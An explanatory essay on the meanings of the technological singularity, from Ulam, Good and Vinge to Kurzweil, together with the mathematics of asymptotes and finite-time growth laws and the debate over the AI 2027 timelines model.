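# Is the Technological Singularity a Forecast or a Limit That Is Never Reached?

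## Where the word came from and what it has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. In most versions, this happens because artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good enough to design better AI, and each improvement leads to more. Mathematicians have discussed the idea since the 1950s and science-fiction writers since the 1980s, and it now appears in growth economics and the business press.

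People disagree about whether the singularity is still ahead. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected it before the middle of this century. Some heads of AI companies now say it is already happening, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Others think it can never arrive, because it is like a line that a curve keeps approaching but never touches. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word for quite different events.

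Most versions use two further terms. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with human-level reasoning across any discipline, whereas earlier systems had it only in the subjects they were trained for. Superintelligence means a mind far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, treats AGI as a milestone that could come before the singularity. A machine might match people at everything and still be unable to improve itself without limit.

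### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity in the sense relevant here is a point where a function has no finite value. Kurzweil illustrates it with y = 1/x. At x = 0.1, y is 10; at x = 0.001, it is 1,000; and y can exceed any number if x is close enough to zero. At x = 0, y has no value because division by zero is undefined. The formula is attractive to a theorist of progress because, if x is the time left until some date and y is the state of technology, it gives a particular day on which technology becomes infinite.

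Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole. When a massive star collapses, the equations give a remnant of zero volume and infinite density. The event horizon is the surface around that centre, and not even light can escape from inside it. The horizon has a finite size, and as Kurzweil points out, gravity is infinite only in theory and only at the centre; the forces are finite wherever anyone could measure them.

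As a metaphor, the centre of a black hole suggests a quantity that grows without bound, while the horizon suggests a limit on what an outsider can see. Nothing need become infinite at the horizon, and a traveller might not notice crossing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this comparison in a remark in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, saying that whoever falls in glides over the horizon and is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, while everything seems the same as before. Writers on technology have borrowed both metaphors, often without saying which they meant.

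### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first known text to apply the word "singularity" to human history is *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician and computing pioneer, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

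That sentence is the whole record. It gives no date and doesn't mention thinking machines, and the wording is Ulam's. He puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the previous sentence but uses none here, and he doesn't say which man raised the idea. Kurzweil nonetheless prints this sentence as von Neumann's own and takes from it the claim that progress is exponential, which it does not contain.

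Ulam's adjective, "essential", may matter too. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function of a complex variable has no limit, finite or infinite. However small the region around the point, the function's values there come as close as one likes to every complex number. By contrast, the size of 1/x simply grows without bound as x nears zero. If Ulam had the technical phrase in mind, he was suggesting unpredictability more than infinite speed. But he may just have meant "fundamental".

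The British statistician I. J. Good connected the idea to machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Good (1962) then argued from cost. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, but a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the baby-level one. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

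Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

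If people build the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is the best they can do, then it designs better than they do and can presumably produce something better than itself. Its successor designs better still, and so on. But Good's premises don't settle how large each improvement is or how long each generation takes. If the first machine has an ability of 1, and the gains after it are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, every generation beats the one before and none ever reaches 2. An explosion requires large gains in short times, which Good asserted with the word "unquestionably" but did not argue for. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

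Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" with Good's machine. *Singularity*, an entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, quotes his recollection that he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It also quotes his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, which Vinge calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The column describes a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The metaphor refers to the centre, though strictly the horizon blocks an outsider's view.

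A decade later, Vinge gave the idea its standard form in a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he argues that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own. He lists four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, human-computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He reasons by analogy that the resulting minds would be as far from humans as humans are from other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. The new minds would run such experiments far faster still. Vinge calls the event a singularity because people's existing models of the world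 would stop working there and have to be discarded.

Vinge thinks von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. His own view is that superhuman intellect is the essence of the singularity, and that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He distinguishes "weakly" superhuman minds, which are equivalent to human minds but run very fast, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a thousand years of thinking by a speeded-up dog would add up to any human insight.

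He also describes what failure would look like, which is unusual for the genre. If the brain were vastly more powerful than most of his colleagues supposed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware performance would start levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further gains. People would remember the period as a golden age, but also as the end of progress.

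Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a mass audience and loosened its meaning. He defines the singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In this version, people merge with the machines rather than being left behind. He says explicitly that growth rates stay finite throughout and only look vertical to an unenhanced human observer. This is mathematically correct, since exponential growth is finite at every date, and so is the "double" exponential growth he sees in computing, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His singularity therefore keeps only the steep curve of the mathematical one. He also treats the horizon as less absolute, saying that he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond it.

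### Nine meanings and four senses

By the time Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed the literature, the term had, as he put it, "an unfortunately large number of meanings". Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine, and observes that Vinge's essay alone uses several. Four senses cover nearly all of what people argue about:

- *Infinite growth at a finite date*: some measure of progress follows a formula whose value is infinite on a particular day.
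- *Intelligence explosion*: AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, and this leads quickly to machines far beyond human intellect.
- *Prediction horizon*: there is a date beyond which forecasts made now are no better than guesses.
- *Change of growth regime*: growth, or the organisation of society behind it, passes in a comparatively short time from one pattern to another.

The table lists the nine meanings beside them. Sandberg did not make the pairings in the last column, and a few are only approximate.

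| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What it claims | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and economy and society change with it | Change of growth regime, if the growth rate itself rises |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of better technology | Intelligence explosion, in a wider form |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Intelligence explosion |
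| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human minds | Intelligence explosion (its result, by whatever road) |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Prediction horizon |
| Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation | Change of growth regime |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis | Change of growth regime |
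| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is where it stops accelerating | Change of growth regime |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress goes to infinity in finite time | Infinite growth at a finite date |

Steady exponential growth fits none of the four senses. An economy that grows by three per cent every year doubles about every 23 years, and no date on its curve stands out from the others. In the inflexion-point sense, the singularity is the moment when progress begins to slow, so two people who both expect it in 2040 could disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down in the 2050s.

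Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He complains that the name has still led critics to assume that the technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Their objection is sound against infinite growth but doesn't apply to the other senses of the word. Infinite growth is connected to a change of regime, however. A formula that goes to infinity at a certain date may describe growth quite well for a time, and Sandberg takes the infinity as a warning that some other pattern must take over before that date.

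Evidence for one sense of the word can be no evidence for another. A model that Sandberg builds from a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this. In it, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows in a straight line. For example, if humans stay at 100 and machines start at 20 and gain 5 points a year, the machines draw level after sixteen years and reach 105 a year later. They eventually surpass humans by any margin, so superintelligence arrives. Yet they still gain only 5 points a year, there is no feedback loop, and no quantity becomes infinite.

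Sandberg adds that people notice differences between minds near their own level much more readily than differences among minds far below it, so in this model decades of steady progress look like stagnation followed by a sudden leap. Machines would have overtaken people, but an observer who took the apparent leap for an intelligence explosion would be wrong. Good's remark about the baby and the baby Newton is also relevant, because if the human range is narrow, even slow progress crosses it quickly.

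The senses also differ in what would refute them. A *coherent forecast* is a claim that could turn out false by a given date, while a *rhetorical limit* is a point that no event could show the world had reached or missed. The sentence in Ulam's obituary, taken as a prediction, is a rhetorical limit, since it gives no date and "human affairs, as we know them" have arguably ended several times since 1958. Good's prediction about the twentieth century was a coherent forecast, and it turned out to be false.

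Vinge's case is harder. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he gave dates so that nobody could accuse him of a prediction that is always thirty years off. This has the form of a forecast, but the dates can test it only if people settle beforehand what counts as greater than human. Vinge also counts a human with a computer as a possible road to superhuman intelligence, and he remarks that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. By that measure, someone could have declared the threshold crossed in 1993, while someone using a stricter measure could deny it in 2030 whatever the machines of that year can do.

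## What the comparison with y = tan(x) shows

The curve of y = tan(x) rises closer and closer to a vertical line but never touches it, so it can illustrate a singularity that people approach but never reach. It can also support the opposite conclusion, depending on what x and y stand for.

Tan(x) is the slope of a line at an angle x to the horizontal. Mathematicians usually give the angle in radians, in which a right angle is π/2, or about 1.5708. A flat line has a slope of 0. A line at half a right angle has a slope of 1, because it rises one metre for every metre it runs. As the line gets closer to vertical, it rises more for each metre it runs.

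| x | Distance from π/2 | tan(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5708 | 1.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.0708 | 14.1 |
| 1.57 | 0.000796 | 1,256 |
| 1.5707 | 0.0000963 | 10,381 |
| 1.5708 | 0.0000037 (past it) | −272,242 |

Close to π/2, tan(x) is almost exactly 1 divided by the remaining distance to π/2, so it behaves like Kurzweil's y = 1/x with that distance in place of x. A line at an angle of π/2 is vertical, so its run is zero and its slope is undefined. The graph of tan(x) has a *vertical asymptote* at x = π/2, a line that the curve never meets but beside which it rises without bound as x increases toward π/2. The angle x can still increase past π/2, just as a ruler can be tilted past vertical.

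### If x is time

In this comparison, x is time and y is the capability of machines, on a scale with no upper end. (The roboticist Hans Moravec derived tan(t) from one of his models of machine progress, so the choice is not entirely artificial.) If one unit of x is ten years, the asymptote is 15.7 years after the start. Capability takes nearly eight years to reach 1 and fifteen to reach 14. It passes 100 about five weeks before the asymptote, 1,000 less than four days before, and a million about five minutes before.

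The date will come, but capability can't be infinite when it does, at least if finite machines can have only finite amounts of it. The formula therefore has to fail before the date.

Sandberg noted that few people expect otherwise, but the formula could still be right about most of what matters. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a curve of this kind might fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capabilities. In the example, a formula that breaks down five minutes before the date has been accurate for values up to a million.

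In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist and self-described sceptic Ed Felten defines a literal singularity as a time when the rate of improvement becomes infinite. He knows of no theoretical reason to expect one. Even infinitely fast progress need not mean that anything has gone very far, because a rate can become infinite while the value stays small. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives an example, in which a population p at time t satisfies p = exp(tp). The population starts at 1, and its growth becomes infinitely fast at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, when it has reached only about 2.7.

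The half-joking blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* applies the time reading to actual data. It fits a hyperbola, which is the shape tan(x) has near π/2, to five measures of AI progress. Four of them gave no date. Their fit kept improving as the asymptote moved further away, because a hyperbola far from its asymptote is nearly a straight line. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI curved towards a finite date, in 2034. The post calls this date "a phase transition marker, not a physical prediction", and doesn't conclude that researchers will publish infinitely many papers that day.

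If the infinite value is impossible, the formula must fail before the date, but it could fail in 2027 as easily as in 2033. The date is only the latest time by which growth of that form must have stopped. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), some writers take such a date as a sign that rapid growth is unsustainable in a finite system, while others, particularly in Big History, take it as a sign of a coming transition or technological shift. The mathematics supports the first interpretation, but other evidence is needed to tell whether a leap, a plateau or a collapse comes next.

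### If x is progress towards a goal

Now let x be progress towards a goal, with π/2 as completion, and let y be the total effort that people have put in. The asymptote now marks completion instead of a date, and x increases only when people put in more effort.

Swapping the curve's axes makes it easier to see what people get for their effort. This gives the inverse of the tangent, arctan(y), which is the angle whose tangent is y. One unit of effort gets people half of the way to the goal. Ten units get them about 93.7 per cent of the way, 100 units 99.4 per cent and 1,000 units 99.9 per cent. Completion is now a *horizontal asymptote*, a level that the curve approaches ever more closely but does not reach with any finite effort. After the first few units, the share of the goal still missing is roughly 0.64 divided by the effort so far, so people must about double their total effort to halve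 what remains.

On this reading, "approached but never reached" is correct. *Why AGI is impossible* makes a similar claim. It defines AGI as the ability to do anything a person might do at a computer terminal, and argues that AI will handle a growing share of those tasks but never all of them. In another version, new work keeps appearing, as it does for the programmer in *the ai progress paradox* who is always "one more compile" from finishing.

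But a goal that gets harder as people approach it may still be reachable. Hot coffee cools ever more slowly, and in the textbook model it never reaches room temperature, because each halving of the temperature difference takes as long as the one before. A straight-sided tank with a hole in the bottom also drains ever more slowly, but in the textbook model each halving of the water level takes only about 71 per cent as long as the one before. These times add up to a finite total, so the tank is empty after about 3.4 times the duration of the first halving. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) defines S-curves to include both those that reach their ceiling in finite time and those that only approach it.

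Anyone who thinks a goal will never be reached has to show more than diminishing returns. On the arctan curve, each halving of the remaining gap eventually takes about twice the resources of the last, which is a strong assumption. If each halving instead took 71 per cent of the resources of the last, returns would still diminish, but people would reach the goal with a modest total. The tangent curve can illustrate the pessimistic assumption, but it is not evidence for it.

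Although no finite effort is enough to reach the goal, whether people ever reach it also depends on how their effort grows over time. At a steady ten units a year, they would be 99.9 per cent of the way there after about 64 years and 99.99 per cent after about 640. If their total effort doubled every year, the remaining distance would roughly halve every year, and they still wouldn't finish. But if total effort followed the tangent curve over time, progress would be steady, since arctan(tan(t)) is just t up to the asymptote, and they would reach the goal on the date when effort became infinite.

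That prospect is unrealistic, but it matters for the logic. The effort reading refutes someone who believes in literally infinite growth only if we also assume that effort stays finite at every date, which the believer denies. We need physics or economics to show that infinite effort is impossible, because it doesn't follow from the shape of the curve.

### Dates, values and thresholds

"Never reached" could apply to a date, to an infinite or complete value, or to some threshold below it. If x is time, the phrase is false of the date and true of the infinite value. If x is progress, it is true of completion. On both readings it is false of every threshold short of the limit. Machines on the time curve pass a capability of 1,000 with days to spare, and people on the effort curve get 99 per cent of the way for about 64 units. When Kevin Kelly writes in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always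 Near* that the singularity "never comes", one has to ask which of these he means. (His own argument doesn't rely on the tangent.)

The physicist Christopher Baird argues against a singularity in *When will the technological singularity occur?* (2013), using the example of a bridge that the wind shakes at its natural frequency. The swings grow exponentially, and if they continued to do so, the bridge would soon be buckling to the moon and back, but it breaks long before that. This is a sound argument against infinite growth, but the break would matter much more to anyone standing on the bridge than whether the swings could grow forever.

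Baird counts the air speed record, which had stood for 37 years at the time, as evidence that technology stagnates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also discusses this record, which levelled off at about 3,500 km/h, and asks whether a similar levelling-off in AI would mean that the curve never reaches the line marked "high". For aircraft, the answer depends on which speed counts as "high". The record is nearly three times the speed of sound at sea level, so a sceptic in 1930 who correctly predicted that speeds would level off would have been badly wrong to infer that nobody would fly faster than sound.

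The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Felten in much the same way in a comment under the CITP post. He agrees that growth rates can't keep rising for ever, but asks whether they could still reach 10 or 100 per cent a year. He thinks most people would count a large enough rise as a singularity.

Only one of the four senses of "singularity", infinite growth at a finite date, requires the limit itself. Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity each require only crossing a threshold, which a curve could do even if it later flattened out.

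The examples above don't show that machines will cross these thresholds, because I placed every threshold below the limit. A real limit could be lower than the threshold.

Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, and gaps in the available training data. Any of them might stop an intelligence explosion well below the limits of intelligence itself. The dispute is then about how high the ceiling is relative to the threshold, which the tangent curve doesn't show.

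### Infinity on one scale and 100 per cent on another

Whether anything becomes infinite can also depend on how people measure it. A system might get 90 per cent of its tasks right and improve by one percentage point a year. Its average number of tasks per failure is then 10 at the start, 20 after five years and 100 after nine. After ten years that number is infinite, because the system no longer fails. A graph of tasks per failure therefore has a vertical asymptote, while a graph of the percentage of tasks done correctly is a straight line that ends at 100 per cent.

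Ord uses this kind of case to argue that a completed singularity need not be absurd. He borrows the physicists' term *coordinate singularity* for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure. The classic example is the event horizon of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations contained an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his coordinates.

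Ord thinks a popular measure of AI progress has a similar weakness. The research organisation METR estimates a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Ord argues that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the benchmark, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

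A change of scale removes an infinity only if the new scale has an upper bound, as arctan does. The logarithm of tan(x) climbs far more slowly than tan(x), but it still has no upper bound as x nears π/2. Some measures are bounded from the start. Two of the five in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a test score and the share of code that AI writes, cannot exceed 100 per cent, so neither could have gone to infinity in 2034 or at any other time.

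### Past the asymptote

Beyond π/2, the tangent curve starts again from minus infinity. It passes through about −34 at x = 1.6, reaches zero at π and rises toward another asymptote at 3π/2. This makes sense for a tilting line, because a line that has passed vertical leans the other way and has a negative slope. Its angle changes smoothly throughout.

Just after π/2, tan(x) is negative, which makes no sense as a measure of machine capability. In the example with ten years to the unit, capability would be about −3,650 one day after the date and would take another 15.7 years to climb back to zero. The absolute value of tan(x) matches tan(x) at every point from 0 up to π/2, but afterwards it comes down from plus infinity, as though the machines were getting steadily weaker. Even a perfect record of the years before the date wouldn't be enough to choose between the two formulas. Forecasting the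 years after it requires knowing what stops the growth, and neither formula includes that.

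## Which growth laws reach infinity at a finite date

A *growth law* gives how fast a quantity grows as a function of its current size. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil discussed which growth law would apply if computers helped design better computers, and Moravec wrote up his equations in 1999 and 2003. Some of the laws they considered reach infinity on a particular date, and others never do. Two laws, one of each kind, can look almost the same for a long time.

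### From Moore's law to the tangent

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) modeled the world's knowledge, W, and the speed of its computers, V. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people do all the research at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals.

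Moravec then supposed that computers do all the research and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards zero, and V becomes infinite at t = 0. V also reaches infinity at a finite date if people keep working at their old pace alongside the computers. Moravec remarked that around t = −1 the curve "might be mistaken for exponential".

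He considered his starting assumption "surely too optimistic". A better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser circuit each multiply the benefit of the others, but a lot of new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect. So he weakened the link between knowledge and speed. He still found a singularity, except when speed rose in direct proportion to knowledge (V = W), which gives exponential growth.

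One of the weaker links produces the tangent. Suppose that the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge, and that the number of computers does too. Total computing power is then W². If computers add to knowledge at that rate and people add to it at a constant rate of 1, then

dW/dt = W² + 1

where dW/dt is the speed at which W grows. Starting from W = 0, the solution is W = tan(t), which is infinite at t = π/2. The people matter mainly at the beginning. By the time W is 10, the computers contribute a hundred times as much as they do.

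V = W gives exponential growth, and V = W² gives a singularity. In 1999 Moravec found the cases between them hard to analyse, and he didn't establish where singularities begin.

### Any exponent above 1

The dividing line is easier to find without the constant contribution from people. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a speed equal to its own size, so that dx/dt = x, then x = e^t. This is exponential growth. The quantity doubles every 0.69 units of time and is finite at every date.

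Now let the speed be the square of the size. At x = 10, the quantity grows at a speed of 100 instead of 10. The solution takes five lines:

1. The law is dx/dt = x².
2. Dividing by x² and multiplying by dt gives dx/x² = dt.
3. Integrating both sides gives −1/x = t + c, where c is a constant.
4. Since x = 1 when t = 0, c must be −1, so 1/x = 1 − t.
5. Therefore x = 1/(1 − t).

The quantity reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8, and it has no finite value at t = 1. (The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted nearly this curve to world population in 1960.)

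Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved all the cases between these two. He wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n, which is 2 when n = 1, 1.1 when n = 10 and 1.01 when n = 100. The law dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), again starting from 1, has the solution

x = (n/(n − t))^n

which is infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 thus puts the singularity at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at t = 100. As the exponent gets closer to 1 the singularity moves further off, but it goes away completely only at an exponent of exactly 1, where the formula turns into e^t. Moravec had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough. In fact any exponent above 1 is enough, if one waits.

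This makes the early part of the curve a poor guide to whether it reaches infinity at a finite date. At t = 1, the law with an exponent of 1.01 gives 2.73, while the exponential gives 2.72. At t = 5 they give 169 and 148. Someone whose measurements could be off by 15 per cent could not tell the two apart even after the quantity had grown about 150-fold, though only the first becomes infinite, at t = 100. Measuring the exponent directly would not help much unless the measurement were extremely precise, because an estimate of 1, give or take 0.01, allows both outcomes.

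### Double exponential growth

Moravec also tried a law only slightly faster than dx/dt = x, namely dx/dt = x(1 + log x), where log is the natural logarithm. The solution is the double exponential exp(exp(t) − 1). It has no singularity, because its logarithm, exp(t) − 1, is finite at every finite t.

For any practical purpose, the double exponential still grows faster than the law with an exponent of 1.1, even though it has no singularity. At t = 5 the double exponential has reached about 10^64, while the other law has reached 1,024. The other law becomes infinite at t = 10, so it must eventually overtake the double exponential, but it does so only when less than 10^-950 of a time unit remains.

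A small change to the speed, making it x(1 + log x)², brings the singularity back. The solution is then exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. For very large x, this speed is lower than x raised to any power above 1, even 1.01, so an exponent above 1 is sufficient for a singularity but not necessary. When Moravec instead multiplied in logarithms of logarithms, he got triple and quadruple exponentials, each far faster than the last but finite at every date.

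Kurzweil explained in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* why he preferred the double exponential. He assumed that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, which he thought conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. On its own, this assumption gives exponential growth. But spending on computers was also growing exponentially, and when he multiplied the two effects he got a double exponential. He also had historical data, in which the doubling time of computing performance at a given price fell from about three years early in the twentieth century to about one year at its end.

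Without the constants, Kurzweil's law is dx/dt = e^t · x, and its solution is Moravec's exp(exp(t) − 1). In Moravec's version growth speeds up because there is more x, while in Kurzweil's it speeds up because people spend more money. Even a perfect fit to the curve could not show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because buyers can stop increasing their budgets. The falling doubling times don't identify the curve either, because they also occur under every law with an exponent above 1.

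### Infinitely many doublings in forty months

The two kinds of curve differ in how quickly their doubling times fall. Suppose a machine's ability takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. A series in which each term is 0.9 times the previous one adds up to its first term divided by 1 − 0.9, or ten times the first term. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 40 months.

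Ability has risen about a thousandfold after ten doublings, at 26 months, and about a millionfold after twenty, at 35 months. The hundredth doubling takes about five minutes and ends about 47 minutes before the end of the forty months.

Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that a runner can never finish a course because he must first cover half of it, then half of what remains, and so on without end. The usual answer is that the stages shorten fast enough to fit into a finite time, as they do for the draining tank. But Zeno's runner covers less ground in each stage and reaches an ordinary finishing line, whereas a machine that doubles its ability in each stage gains more each time than in all the earlier stages combined. Even if the lengths of its stages add up to a finite time, that doesn't show that the machine could keep doubling until the end of it.

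Doubling times can also fall for ever without growth reaching infinity at a finite date. Under Moravec's double exponential, the second doubling takes 65 per cent as long as the first, the tenth takes 91 per cent as long as the ninth, and the hundredth takes 99 per cent as long as the ninety-ninth. The sum of these times has no upper limit. For laws with an exponent above 1, the percentage is constant and depends on the exponent. The table gives examples, all with a first doubling of four months.

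| Length of each doubling, as a share of the last | Exponent in the growth law | Months for the first ten doublings | Months until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 70% | 1.51 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 26.1 | 40 |
| 92% | 1.12 | 28.3 | 50 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 38.2 | 400 |
| 100% | 1 | 40 | Never |

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If each later doubling takes 99 per cent as long as the one before, growth reaches infinity after about 33 years, but if every doubling takes the same time, it never does. The first thousandfold rise takes almost as long in both cases, with a difference of less than two months.

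### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become far better than people at every intellectual task during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provided part of the argument for the date. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. To do this, it extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system has an 80 per cent chance of completing.

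Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent probability to steady doubling and 45 per cent to each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. Jurkovic gave these 50 and 40 per cent, and both gave 10 per cent to doublings that get slower.

On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, so the forecast didn't depend on reaching infinity. The accelerating curve reaches ten years after about 37 months, and steady doubling takes about 73. Both dates moved earlier once the forecasters allowed for AI speeding up its own development. If the required horizon were actually a thousand times longer, the accelerating curve would reach it about five months later, and the steady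 one about 45 months later. Nobody knows how capable a superhuman coder must be, but the answer hardly changes the date for anyone who accepts the accelerating curve.

In June 2025 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, worked out the equation for this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland and Jurkovic had described the curve only in words. The time it takes to reach infinity is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks, whatever the starting horizon. Even a curve that started at a nanosecond would reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029. For dates after the infinity, the equation gives complex numbers, much as tan(x) gives negative numbers just past its own infinity.

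titotal also complained that the forecasters had fixed the shrinkage at 10 per cent without explaining why, and without allowing for any uncertainty about it, although few numbers in the model mattered more. A chart that the group used to illustrate its forecast had a caption saying that each doubling gets 15 per cent easier. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that would bring the infinity forward from 45 months to 30. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the chart did not come from the model.

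AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December, argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are, not on the date. If doubling a 15-minute horizon takes 4.5 months, then doubling a 7.5-minute horizon should take 5 months, and the horizon reaches infinity 5 months later. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, infinity would be about 160 years away.

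This is mathematically correct. In Moravec's laws the speed depends on x, so a lower starting value gives a slower start. titotal's result comes from changing the horizon while holding the doubling time fixed, which amounts to switching to a different growth law. But the reply doesn't answer the objection to the 10 per cent, and the date depends on that number just as much.

METR's data can't determine which growth law is right. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique. It also agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's figures was weak evidence for an accelerating curve, and said that it relied more on two conceptual arguments.

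One argument is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one task to another, while short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are many more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones. Neither side had measurements of how difficult the doublings are.

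The other argument is that the horizon must eventually become infinite. METR's researchers had themselves pointed out that if a system can complete every task human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 80 per cent, there is no limit to the length of task it can complete at that rate. If people can build such a system with a finite amount of computing, the curve must reach infinity at a finite point. Lifland and Jurkovic had raised the idea in a footnote but were unsure of it, since a system's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer. By December the group thought it more likely that the rate would rise with length, or level off above 80 per cent.

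A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project blog objected that such growth is "unphysical". That would be a good objection to infinite computing power, but as Ord pointed out, an infinite time horizon requires only that a system be reliable. A different weakness of the argument is that it concerns only the end of the curve. Horizons could double steadily for twenty years and bend upward in the last few months. The AI Futures Project called something like this conceivable but expected the bend to be noticeable earlier.

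### What the later versions changed

The critique did change the forecast, but mostly through other parts of the model. titotal had found signs of a bug that overstated how much AI would speed up AI research before a superhuman coder arrived, and fixing it delayed Lifland's median date by about nine months. Together with earlier changes, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, this moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30.

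AI Futures Project then replaced the whole model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because it models AI's acceleration of its own development more cautiously. The new model keeps the accelerating curve but plots it against "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data) instead of calendar time. In its central estimate, each doubling requires 92 per cent of what the previous one did, instead of 90 per cent.

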